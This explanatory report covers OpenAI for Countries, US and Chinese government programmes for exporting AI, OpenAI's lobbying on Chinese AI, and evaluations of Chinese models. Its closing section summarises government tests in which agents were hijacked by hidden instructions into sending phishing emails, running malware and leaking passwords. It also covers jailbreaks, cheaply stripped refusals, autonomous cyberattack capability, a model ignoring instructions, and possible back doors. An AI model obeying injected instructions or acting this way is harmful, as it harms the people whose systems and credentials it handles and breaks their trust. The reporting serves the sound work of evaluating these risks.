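# OpenAI for Countries and the competition with Chinese AI for global adoption

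## What OpenAI and China each offer other countries

OpenAI for Countries is a programme in which OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, offers to help foreign governments build data centres and to give their citizens a localised ChatGPT. OpenAI launched it on May 7, 2025, as an extension of Stargate, the data centre project it had announced that January with the American software and cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. One of OpenAI's arguments for the programme is that countries will otherwise build on Chinese AI.

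Those countries can turn to Chinese suppliers for chips, cloud computing and, above all, models, many of which anyone can download for free. The US government runs an export programme for American AI and leads a supply-chain coalition called Pax Silica. The Chinese government has its Belt and Road infrastructure initiative and, since July 2026, an international AI organisation based in Shanghai.

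### The AI stack

The AI stack is the set of layers needed to run AI, with chips at the bottom. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised processors, and serving it to millions of users (inference) takes many more. The American company Nvidia designs the most sought-after chips. Data centres house the chips and supply them with power, cooling and fast connections. Cloud companies rent out the computing capacity, so a ministry or a bank can use AI without owning chips. The next layer is models, the trained systems that produce text, code or images. The top layer is applications, the products that people open, such as ChatGPT or a program that writes up a doctor's notes.

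A country can get its chips, cloud services and AI models from different suppliers, because a contract for one does not by itself determine the others. A bank in Nairobi could rent Nvidia chips from an American cloud company, run a Chinese model on them and put its own brand on the app. Its customers could not easily tell that the model was Chinese. Some combinations take more work, since engineers have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips before it runs well on Chinese ones.

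### Closed and open-weight models

A model consists largely of parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training to improve the model's outputs. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers or with an authorised host, and users send requests and receive answers. The developer can raise the price, replace the model with a newer version or cut a customer off.

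The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone can then download the model, modify it and run it on their own machines, so sensitive data can stay there. The developer has no practical way to take the copy back. However, users have to find their own chips and engineers, and have no guarantee that the next version will be open too. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026), a report for Singapore's *Straits Times*, distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones, whose developers also release the code and training data.

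Most of the best American models are closed, while most of the comparable Chinese ones are open-weight or open-source. Lim and Wen add that this difference is not necessarily the result of a geopolitical plan. But OpenAI also released open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025.

Open models matter to governments that want sovereign AI, meaning the ability to run and control AI, or the data it uses, on their own terms. They also make the competition hard to track, because downloading a model requires no treaty or purchase order. A Chinese model can therefore spread in a country whose government has signed with an American company.

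### OpenAI's offer

In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2025) set out five terms:

- **Data centres.** OpenAI would work with a country to build data centre capacity on its territory. The stated benefits are control over the country's data, new local industries and an easier way to adapt AI using private data.
- **ChatGPT.** Citizens would get a version adapted to their language and culture, with healthcare, education and public services as the main uses.
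- **Security.** OpenAI would keep developing the safety and security controls around its models, including the physical security of the data centres.
- **A start-up fund.** OpenAI and local investors would both put in capital to seed a national AI industry.
- **Investment in Stargate.** Partner countries would put money into expanding the global Stargate project, and so, in OpenAI's words, into "continued US-led AI leadership".

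The first goal was 10 projects with individual countries or regions.

A partner gets a data centre and a fund, but it also invests in Stargate abroad and, as Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* noted, helps pay for the infrastructure. The same report described global expansion as one key to making OpenAI's massive investments pay off. The US government is a third party to every deal because it controls exports of advanced chips, and OpenAI said it would work with Washington to determine where its technology could go.

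OpenAI mainly offers countries sovereignty over their data. A data centre inside the country can keep health or tax records under national law, but ChatGPT remains a closed product, so the government still depends on OpenAI for the model. At the launch, it was unclear how far OpenAI would let a country change that model. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Axios that the deals would differ and that some places might want only "an inference model for a specific purpose". In February 2026, OpenAI added a set of principles for localising ChatGPT.

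OpenAI describes this as spreading "democratic AI", by which it means AI that people are free to use and direct as they choose, that governments cannot use to amass control, and that companies supply in a free market. Many people, in the United States and elsewhere, disagree about what the phrase should cover. The announcement did not ask partners to avoid Chinese models. The terms cover what OpenAI and the partner will build and fund together, and leave open what else the partner's companies, universities and agencies may run.

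### Chinese suppliers

China has the least to sell at the chip layer. Its main alternative to American chips is Ascend, a line of AI processors from the telecommunications company Huawei. American export controls keep Huawei from using the most advanced foreign chip factories, which limits how powerful its chips are and how many it can make. The US Commerce Department also discouraged foreign buyers in May 2025 by warning companies that using Ascend chips, even outside the United States, could violate American export rules.

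Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent run cloud businesses outside China, with data centres in regions including Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Latin America. They compete there with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and rent out computing power in much the same way.

China is strongest in models. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American systems of the time at a much lower price. Alibaba publishes the Qwen family, which ranges from models that run on a laptop to ones that need a server. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, launched the open-weight Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026, the opening day of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Kimi K3 rivals leading systems from OpenAI and Anthropic on several benchmarks, according to Lim and Wen, and its release contributed to a sharp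 fall in American and South Korean chip shares.

Chinese developers also run their own apps. DeepSeek's app sends users' data to servers in China, but a hospital that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on its own machines sends nothing to DeepSeek. The hospital still inherits any biases or security weaknesses in the model.

Many governments face a choice between the most advanced chips and models, which are American, and Chinese systems that are cheaper and more open. ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the dilemma in roughly those terms. The choice is considerably less stark because countries can run Chinese models on American chips.

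### How the US government backs American AI

On July 23, 2025, eleven weeks after OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025). Its stated policy is to extend American leadership in AI and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. Trump told the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program and invite consortia of companies to propose packages covering the full AI stack. He also backed the packages the department chose with federal loans and loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance and feasibility studies.

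The order divides the stack slightly differently from the usual scheme. It groups chips, data storage, cloud services and networking into a single hardware layer and adds separate layers for data preparation and security, alongside those for models and applications. Hyperdimensional's *Don't Overthink "The AI Stack"*, a commentary on the order, reported much confusion about the term inside and outside government. In an October 2025 Federal Register notice, the Commerce Department asked the public whether the layers needed clarifying and whether it should encourage more modular consortia.

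The department published the detailed rules in April 2026, in a call for proposals in the Federal Register (2026). A consortium had to cover all five layers. The department would presume that a package had enough American content if at least 51% of the value of its hardware came from the United States, though a package below that threshold could still qualify. No consortium member could come from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. The department also would not designate any package containing an open-weight model from a country of concern.

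Proposals had a better chance if they targeted markets where a buyer was choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern, and where American engagement could sway the decision. That nearly describes a swing country, one that has committed to neither the American nor the Chinese stack. The restrictions apply to sellers, so a consortium may not include Qwen in its package, but the call for proposals does not bar a foreign customer from running Qwen alongside it. A customer may also buy only some of the layers.

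Companies submitted 78 applications by the summer deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, after "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export 'Super Intelligence'* (Stan, 2026) reports that American commercial diplomats will now present the packages to foreign buyers as a "menu". The chosen consortia get introductions to foreign governments, faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Under the April rules, none of this guarantees an export licence, a loan or a sale. A second phase, open for applications from November 30, lets companies seek support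 for a single deal without offering the whole stack.

OpenAI can benefit from the scheme without leading a consortium. Only the largest supplier in each layer has to be a member, so one company's package can include another's models. The package from the software company Salesforce, for instance, combines its own models with those of third parties. Stan also reported that the administration was expected to name OpenAI an "AI national champion", together with Nvidia and Anthropic. The Commerce Department can still support American companies outside the programme, so OpenAI can keep negotiating with governments directly, as it has done since before the order.

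Washington presents these exports as a route to sovereign AI for its allies. At a summit in India in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, promised "real AI sovereignty" and rejected global AI governance, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). But the United States also tightly controls the hardware. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from November, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau considers chips more likely to be diverted than in most countries. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet certain reporting requirements. An American operator can therefore obtain chips more easily in those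 five countries than a local one can, which gives companies like OpenAI more bargaining power in any talks about a data centre.

Pax Silica is the diplomatic side of this effort. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel founded the coalition in December 2025 to secure supply chains for AI, from critical minerals and energy to semiconductors and data centres. By August 2026, its founding declaration had 25 signatories and a separate statement on expanding access to AI had 35, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reported that signatories of a joint statement in June agreed to explore exporting AI stacks together. In November, ten countries, including India, signed a further declaration in San Francisco, according to the Deccan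 Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

Joining Pax Silica does not exempt a country from export controls; Singapore, a founding member, is on the November licence list. The coalition also binds its members only loosely. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* takes a favourable view of it but records complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

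### How the Chinese government backs Chinese AI

China's oldest program for competing in this area is the Belt and Road Initiative, which Xi Jinping launched in 2013. Chinese state banks and companies use it to finance and build railways, ports, power plants and telecommunications networks abroad. It was not designed for AI, but data centres need power and fibre, and many countries that might buy Chinese AI already have Chinese contractors and lenders working there.

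China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026, with 29 founding countries, including Pakistan, Russia and Kazakhstan. WAICO focuses more on rules and cooperation than on supply chains, and one attraction for members is a say in regional and global AI standards. Many analysts see it as a rival to Pax Silica.

Xi opened that month's conference in person, for the first time since the event began in 2018. He promised support for open-source models and offered AI as an "international public good". He also warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". The offer was aimed mainly at developing countries. It also suited Chinese companies' existing practice of publishing their models, which are available to everyone whether or not their government joins any program.

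Each side accuses the other of seeking control. The State Department has said that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while participating substantively in initiatives with a competing vision. A few countries have already joined both Pax Silica and a competing initiative. China's embassy in Washington replied that major countries should not own AI. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the Pax Silica signatories an exclusive small circle that was politicising the AI supply chain.

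### Does the data centre decide the model?

OpenAI's argument about China assumes that if a country builds its data centres with OpenAI, its people and companies will tend to use American AI. This could happen through lock-in, where switching suppliers costs so much that users stay with their first one. Free open-weight models weaken lock-in because they also run on American hardware and cost little to try.

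Whether an infrastructure deal decides which AI a country ends up using is therefore an empirical question. OpenAI states its case most fully in its testimony and submissions to the US government. Evaluations of Chinese models help show what a country would risk or give up by choosing them, and download and usage figures give some idea of who has already chosen them. The most direct evidence is what governments and companies went on to use in the countries that signed deals with OpenAI.

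## What OpenAI has told Congress and the US government about Chinese AI

OpenAI has given its views on Chinese AI in submissions to federal agencies, letters to Congress, Senate testimony and posts written largely for a Washington audience. This advocacy is good evidence of what OpenAI asked for and how it justified its requests, but much weaker evidence of how Chinese models behave or why countries adopt them, because OpenAI mostly makes claims about those things without supporting data.

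### The March 2025 submission

On March 13, 2025, eight weeks before the launch of OpenAI for Countries, Lehane (2025) sent OpenAI's proposals for a national AI Action Plan to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He described a contest between American-led democratic AI and the AI of a Chinese Communist Party determined to lead the world by 2030. He wrote that DeepSeek's R1 was at best on par with several American models, but that it showed the American lead was narrow and shrinking.

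Lehane compared DeepSeek with Huawei, whose network equipment the US government regards as a security threat. He argued that DeepSeek's models were risky to build on in critical infrastructure because the Chinese government could compel the company to manipulate them, and that Chinese law required the company to hand over user data on demand. He also claimed that DeepSeek's models more readily explain how to commit crimes such as identity fraud, and linked to a security evaluation by the American networking company Cisco. He claimed that China would spread its AI through the Belt and Road Initiative by "coercing" countries that need AI tools and infrastructure money, but he cited no source for this and named no country where it had happened.

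Lehane said American export policy should aim at "winning diffusion", meaning that as much of the world as possible would share democratic values and build on democratic infrastructure. He explained this with two terms from sales planning. The total addressable market was the whole world except China and its few allies. The serviceable addressable market was the countries that would prefer to build on "democratic rails", and he said the government should get as many of them as possible to commit.

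He proposed to keep, in a looser form, the AI diffusion rule, a Biden administration regulation that sorted countries into three tiers for exports of chips:

- **Tier I** would take in American allies and other countries that commit to democratic AI principles and are unlikely to let chips leak to China.
- **Tier II** would shrink to countries with a history of letting controlled chips or other American technology leak. They would face stricter security requirements and could earn promotion.
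- **Tier III** would consist of China and a small group of countries aligned with it, with no access to democratic AI systems.

Lehane also wanted to abolish the rule's national caps on computing power.

His proposed bans on Chinese technology were narrower than a ban on DeepSeek. The United States would coordinate "global bans on CCP-aligned AI infrastructure, including Huawei chips". Separately, data centres in Tier I countries that run on American technology might have to exclude Chinese-made equipment and "models that violate user privacy and create security risks". That phrase could cover every Chinese model, if they are all assumed to do these things, or only the models that do. On either reading, a company could still have downloaded DeepSeek's weights and run them on its own American chips.

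OpenAI also cited competition with China to support requests that had little to do with exports. Lehane asked the federal government to override state AI laws and to protect the training of models on copyrighted material. He wrote that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers had unlimited data and American ones lost the fair use defence. Fortune (2025) noted how often OpenAI invoked China and summarised the company's message as a warning that China would take the lead if OpenAI did not get its way.

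### Altman's Senate testimony

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8, 2025, the day after OpenAI for Countries launched. In the written version, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he called for an American-led AI built on democratic values to prevail over "an authoritarian one", without naming China or DeepSeek. He wrote that the programme responded to governments' requests for AI infrastructure, and that their investment in Stargate would support a growing global network effect for democratic AI.

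The senators brought up China repeatedly, and Altman sounded calmer about it than Lehane had. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), published by Tech Policy Press, he told the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, that DeepSeek was "not a huge deal". He said it had made a good open model and an app that briefly overtook ChatGPT in downloads. It would be bad if that app became the world's default, he said, but this did not seem to be happening. He also welcomed the end of the diffusion rule, whose tiers Lehane had proposed to keep.

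Andy Kim, a Democrat from New Jersey, asked Altman whether other nations building on American infrastructure would more or less guarantee, or at least make it very likely, that their consumers use American products. OpenAI for Countries depends on the answer. Altman said it probably made this "marginally more likely". He then gave a different reason to want American infrastructure abroad, saying that a stack the United States does not trust could contain back doors or corrupt data. He also expected companies to increasingly design chips, models and products together, so that separating the layers would not work well in practice.

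Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, worried that developers in poorer countries would build on Chinese open models. Altman replied that OpenAI would release a leading open model that summer because it wanted people to build on the American stack.

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, made the boldest claims about adoption that day. He said the race would depend on whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely, and that the lesson of Huawei's 5G networks was that whoever arrives first is hard to displace. Altman agreed that adoption mattered, but he put more weight on products that improve as people use them. He said a rival could not easily catch up with such products just by making good chips and models, and admitted that he was "talking my book a little bit".

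### Zhipu AI and the swing states

Seven weeks later OpenAI made the lock-in argument itself. Its newsletter post *Chinese Progress at the Front* described Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up that some Chinese media were calling China's answer to OpenAI for Countries. Zhipu was offering national language models, private servers built with Huawei, and advice on governing AI to governments and state-owned firms in seven countries, including Indonesia, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI said Zhipu's goal was to lock Chinese systems and standards into emerging markets before American or European rivals could.

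To support its claim that Zhipu had state ties, OpenAI cited over $1.4 billion in state-backed investment and the company's place on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade blacklist. It gave less detail about Zhipu's sales, listing initiatives with several countries but no contract values or user numbers, and it conceded that the projects were smaller than Stargate. OpenAI wrote that Zhipu was "offering" AI to governments, while Reuters (2025) reported that Zhipu "provides" it and was making notable progress in winning government contracts. OpenAI's post therefore shows that a Chinese company was competing for these governments' business, but not that any of them had become dependent on it. OpenAI was looking for business in some of the same places. Axios' *OpenAI flags China's global ambitions* (2025) reported that it had been pitching infrastructure partnerships to companies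 in the Middle East and Asia, and Quartz's *OpenAI says a Chinese startup is gaining ground* described OpenAI and Zhipu as direct competitors.

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, the open model Altman had promised, and presented it as foreign policy. In *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), the company said it would include the models in OpenAI for Countries. It wrote that powerful open-weight models would give "swing states" an incentive to build on democratic rather than autocratic AI. It called AI models a form of soft power and argued that the country with the most widely adopted models shapes the standards others follow. It also expected a network effect, in which developers who work on the same model improve it for one another, as they have with the free operating system Linux.

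### Two stacks

In December 2025, OpenAI responded to the International Trade Administration's request for comments on the American AI Exports Program. Washington Technology's *Industry calls for US leadership in AI as a democratic imperative* quotes the submission by Benjamin Schwartz, OpenAI's head of infrastructure partnerships and policy. Schwartz wrote that the world was converging on two AI stacks, a Chinese one that was "state-directed, closed, and surveillance-heavy" and an American one that was democratic, market-driven and safety-aligned. He said every country would end up on one or the other, even without choosing. He recommended that the government build consortia that give foreign partners a stake in the American stack and give American companies a stake in the success of the partner countries' leading firms.

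Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also urged the department to promote American AI abroad, with more emphasis on trusted partners and secure operators. In *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* (2025), the Washington think tank ITIF advised the department to advertise clear economic and security benefits instead of using "values-based framing". It also pointed out that OpenAI and other American companies were already launching large deployments abroad through ordinary commercial channels.

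### The distillation accusation

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI wrote to the House Select Committee on China about distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. It accused DeepSeek of using disguised access to American models to "free-ride" on their capabilities, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Neither DeepSeek nor its parent company, High-Flyer, immediately responded to a request for comment, according to a Reuters report in The News, a Pakistani paper.

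Google, Anthropic and xAI have made accusations similar to OpenAI's against Chinese companies, according to Mahmood's written testimony to the same committee in April. The White House issued a memo on distillation that month. China's embassy in Washington responded to the memo, though not to OpenAI's letter, by objecting to "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies and saying that China values intellectual property, as WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, reported. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treated the accusation as a pretext for a new round of technology controls.

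If OpenAI's accusation is right, American research spending partly explains why Chinese models are so good for their price. That gives Washington a reason to act against the Chinese developers, but it adds little to the case for OpenAI for Countries, because it gives a ministry in Jakarta, for example, little reason to turn down a cheap model.

### A softer tone in 2026

In May 2026, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping, Lehane said OpenAI would support a global AI governance body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). Fourteen months earlier, he had put China in the tier of countries with no access to American AI.

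On May 26, Lehane (2026) wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress about "strategic compute", a dedicated government supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff for running the most advanced models. He compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the US government's emergency oil stock. He warned of unnamed "adversaries" and mentioned helping allies and other nations build on democratic AI, but did not name China.

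Over the summer OpenAI turned to international standards. In July, SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported that Altman had proposed a US-led forum to set AI standards and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. On September 9, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane called for compatible international approaches to managing risk, including agreement on when AI development should slow or stop. He again did not name China. On September 21, OpenAI asked Washington to lead work on global technical standards, just as American and Chinese officials began a week of talks on AI safety, according to *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026).

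The tone had clearly softened, partly because the subject had changed. In 2025 OpenAI wrote mostly about exports and market share, where China is a competitor, while these later documents were about safety rules and government computing. OpenAI also kept some of the older language. *Keeping America out in front on AI* described cooperation between AI safety institutes as something for "democracies and like-minded nations".

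### The argument in five premises

OpenAI has not set out its case for the programme as a single chain of reasoning, but its documents contain five premises:

1. Chinese models carry state risk, because the Chinese government can compel their developers to hand over data or manipulate the models.
2. Adoption is contested now, and many countries could still go either way.
3. Early adoption locks countries in.
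4. Building a country's AI infrastructure makes its people and companies more likely to use the builder's AI.
5. Wide use of US-led AI spreads democratic values.

OpenAI concludes that the US government should help American companies build AI abroad, and that OpenAI for Countries serves the national interest. The third and fourth premises connect the worry about China to the programme. If they are false, a data centre deal would do little about the danger from Chinese AI, even if that danger is as great as Lehane says.

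Whether the first premise holds depends on how a country uses a Chinese model. Lehane's point about user data applies to DeepSeek's own app and online service, but not to copies of the model that users run themselves. Smith told the Senate that Microsoft barred its employees from using the DeepSeek app, but had analysed the open model and changed it to remove harmful side effects. OpenAI's best reply is that a developer could hide harmful behaviour in the weights before publishing them, and that few ministries have engineers as good as Microsoft's at finding it.

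### Commercial interest

OpenAI would gain from almost everything it asked for in 2025. Fewer limits on chip exports would let it build more data centres abroad, bans on Huawei chips would weaken competing offers such as Zhipu's, and its partners' money would help pay for Stargate. OpenAI needs a great deal of that money, because the investment planned for Stargate is over $400 billion in three years, according to its October 2025 submission to the White House science office (OpenAI, 2025).

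OpenAI may be right despite its interest in the outcome, which Altman admitted to the Senate. It has also asked for rules that would constrain it. In September 2026 Lehane called for mandatory national safety requirements and said developers should slow down if they could not otherwise meet safety standards. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks OpenAI lobbies only for its own profit. But OpenAI has a strong commercial reason to believe its claims about lock-in and infrastructure, so those still need evidence from someone else.

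### The dispute over "democratic"

OpenAI's definition of democratic AI rules out governments using AI to amass control, but the company's partners include the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. In March 2025 Lehane proposed that countries qualify for Tier I partly by deploying AI in ways that give their citizens more freedom. He also suggested that data centres should not support military or intelligence work for human rights violators.

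Those principles would mean more if OpenAI could enforce them. *Our Approach to Security*, its security statement for the programme, describes safeguards for its models, oversight of everyone with access to them, and a risk review before each deployment. These measures protect the technology from theft and misuse in general, but OpenAI does not list specific limits on what a partner government may do to its own citizens with ChatGPT.

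OpenAI could reply that "democratic" describes the technology and the terms on which people use it, whatever the partner's system of government. It could add that Zhipu was already making offers in the Emirates, so if American companies refused, the country might turn to a less scrupulous supplier. And because OpenAI keeps control of its closed models, it could cut off an abusive customer. This is a serious case for doing business with the Emirates, but it justifies the deal as a way to keep China out. The fifth premise also requires that using American AI makes a country freer, and OpenAI has offered no evidence of that. If the US government followed ITIF's advice to leave values out of the sales pitch, it would at least not have to defend that claim.

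### "Closed" Chinese AI

Schwartz was wrong to describe the Chinese stack as closed if he meant the models. Lehane had called DeepSeek "freely available" nine months earlier, and Stanford University's research institute HAI has described Chinese open-weight models as spreading around the world. OpenAI's own flagship models are closed. This contrast became more awkward in July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

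OpenAI's best defence is that "closed" refers to the political system behind the models, with its censorship and state direction, which is a reasonable description of China. But a government that downloads a Chinese model's weights has more control over its copy than a ChatGPT customer has over ChatGPT. Lehane seemed to recognise the appeal of this in September 2026, when he wrote that most open models compete on cost, control and latency (how quickly they respond) and can suit countries that want to run AI locally.

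Open weights also undermine the claim that every country will end up on one of two stacks, because Chinese models run on American chips. OpenAI could cite Altman's prediction that the layers will become harder to separate, but that is an engineering forecast, and Schwartz wrote as if the outcome were already settled.

### Lock-in and infrastructure

OpenAI has been least consistent about the two premises its programme most needs. Altman told Kim that infrastructure makes adoption only marginally more likely. If OpenAI can win over a swing state with a free download, as the gpt-oss release implies, then the data centre is not essential, and a better free download from China could win the same country back. Linux is an odd comparison because, although it became a shared standard for developers, people in both China and the United States run it without siding with either country.

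The best reply is that each OpenAI for Countries deal can also include a localised ChatGPT for citizens and money for local start-ups, so the programme does not rely on a data centre alone to create demand. Even a small effect would matter if repeated in dozens of countries. Altman's remarks about products that improve with use suggest why people might then stay with ChatGPT. But that explanation depends on people liking ChatGPT, which they can use without an OpenAI data centre in their country.

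## What tests and usage data show about Chinese models

OpenAI's warnings about Chinese models cover three risks. A company in China may receive users' data. A model may have learned in training to repeat the Chinese government's views, or to behave in more harmful ways. A model may also comply too readily with attackers or with people who want help with a crime. A government that runs the weights on its own servers avoids the first risk but still faces the second, and it has to manage much of the third itself.

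Much of the public evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. The department also runs the AI exports program, and CAISI's mandate includes helping to ensure American dominance of international standards, according to NIST's page under the office's new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISI therefore has some reason to find fault with Chinese models, but it has also published results favourable to them, which makes its criticisms easier to believe.

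### Data sent to China

DeepSeek's own service stores user data in China, including prompts, responses, account details and device data, according to the Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek*. CyberScoop reported that the House Select Committee on China called DeepSeek's website and app a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering". This concern is about legal powers and where the servers are, so testing the model cannot confirm it or rule it out.

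The concern largely disappears when someone else runs the model. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI released in June 2026 under its new name, Z.ai. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, ran them on its own cloud servers using Nvidia chips, and sent nothing to Z.ai. India, which had banned several Chinese apps over data security, said in early 2025 that it would allow DeepSeek on Indian servers, according to China Media Project's *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit* (2025).

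Even two Republican committee chairmen who published a very critical report on Chinese models in November 2026 wrote that hosting the models on American soil makes it much less likely that users' data will go straight to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

### Behaviour trained into the weights

Censorship is the best documented behaviour that remains in Chinese models after they are downloaded. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks covering performance, security and political content. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

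How much a model censors can depend heavily on the language. In late 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions in four languages. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. A ministry in Bogotá would probably see little censorship, while a school in Singapore that teaches in Chinese could see a lot.

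Developers have found the bias hard to remove. China Media Project found that versions of DeepSeek's R1 that volunteers had "uncensored" stopped refusing questions about Taiwan but still answered that the island had been part of China "since ancient times". According to the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, testers consistently found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove "information guidance", the Chinese Communist Party's policy of steering public opinion as well as blocking what it dislikes. People who use the finished product may not know that it contains a Chinese model.

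Sabotage would be much more serious than bias. The closest evidence of it is independent researchers' finding that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. The House chairmen cite this work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The result does not establish intent, because training a model to avoid a subject could also make it worse at other tasks that mention it. CAISI, whose mandate includes looking for back doors, has not reported one in its published findings on DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, though this is only mildly reassuring because a good back door is hard to find.

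### Weak safeguards

Attackers can hijack an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email and a web browser, by hiding instructions in a message or document the agent reads. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulated office, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

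Z.ai's model did much better ten months later. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers tried 31 publicly known attacks through emails, calendar events and documents, and none of them hijacked the model. When testers used an automated system to refine attacks against each model, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The 2025 results for DeepSeek's models therefore don't show a permanent trait of Chinese AI.

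GLM-5.2 was weaker at preventing misuse. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw). It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

The comparison slightly favors the American models. CAISI tested them with their developers' extra filters but tested the Chinese models without any, as a customer who downloaded the weights would run them. A ministry with enough staff could add its own filters and close part of the gap.

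Someone with bad intentions can strip out a model's refusals. The House chairmen reported that testers cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400. Anyone running an open-weight model, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, can weaken its safeguards.

The danger also grows as the models improve. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular later tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks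 at least once and repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. Z.ai wrote in the model card for *GLM-5.3* that the model's hacking ability had developed faster than the company expected.

A country cannot protect itself from this kind of misuse by choosing American AI. In autumn 2026, attackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks with a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Very few South Koreans use DeepSeek. Hijacking, by contrast, harms whoever runs the agent, so weak safeguards against hijacking, rather than misuse, should count when a government chooses a supplier.

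### Capability and price

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI combined the results of many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from school testing that gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when the two scores are equal. On CAISI's published scale, every extra 200 points of ability triples the odds of success.

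DeepSeek's own benchmarks suggested a lag of only about two months. CAISI's estimate is probably better, because its benchmarks included private tests, which a developer is less likely to have trained on, and because CAISI chose the benchmarks before it saw the results.

CAISI compared the model's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model similar in both ability and price per token. A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.

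| Spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input, per million tokens | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Repeated (cached) input, per million tokens | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output, per million tokens | $3.48 | $4.50 |
| Overall ability score | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 90% | 87% |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 73% |

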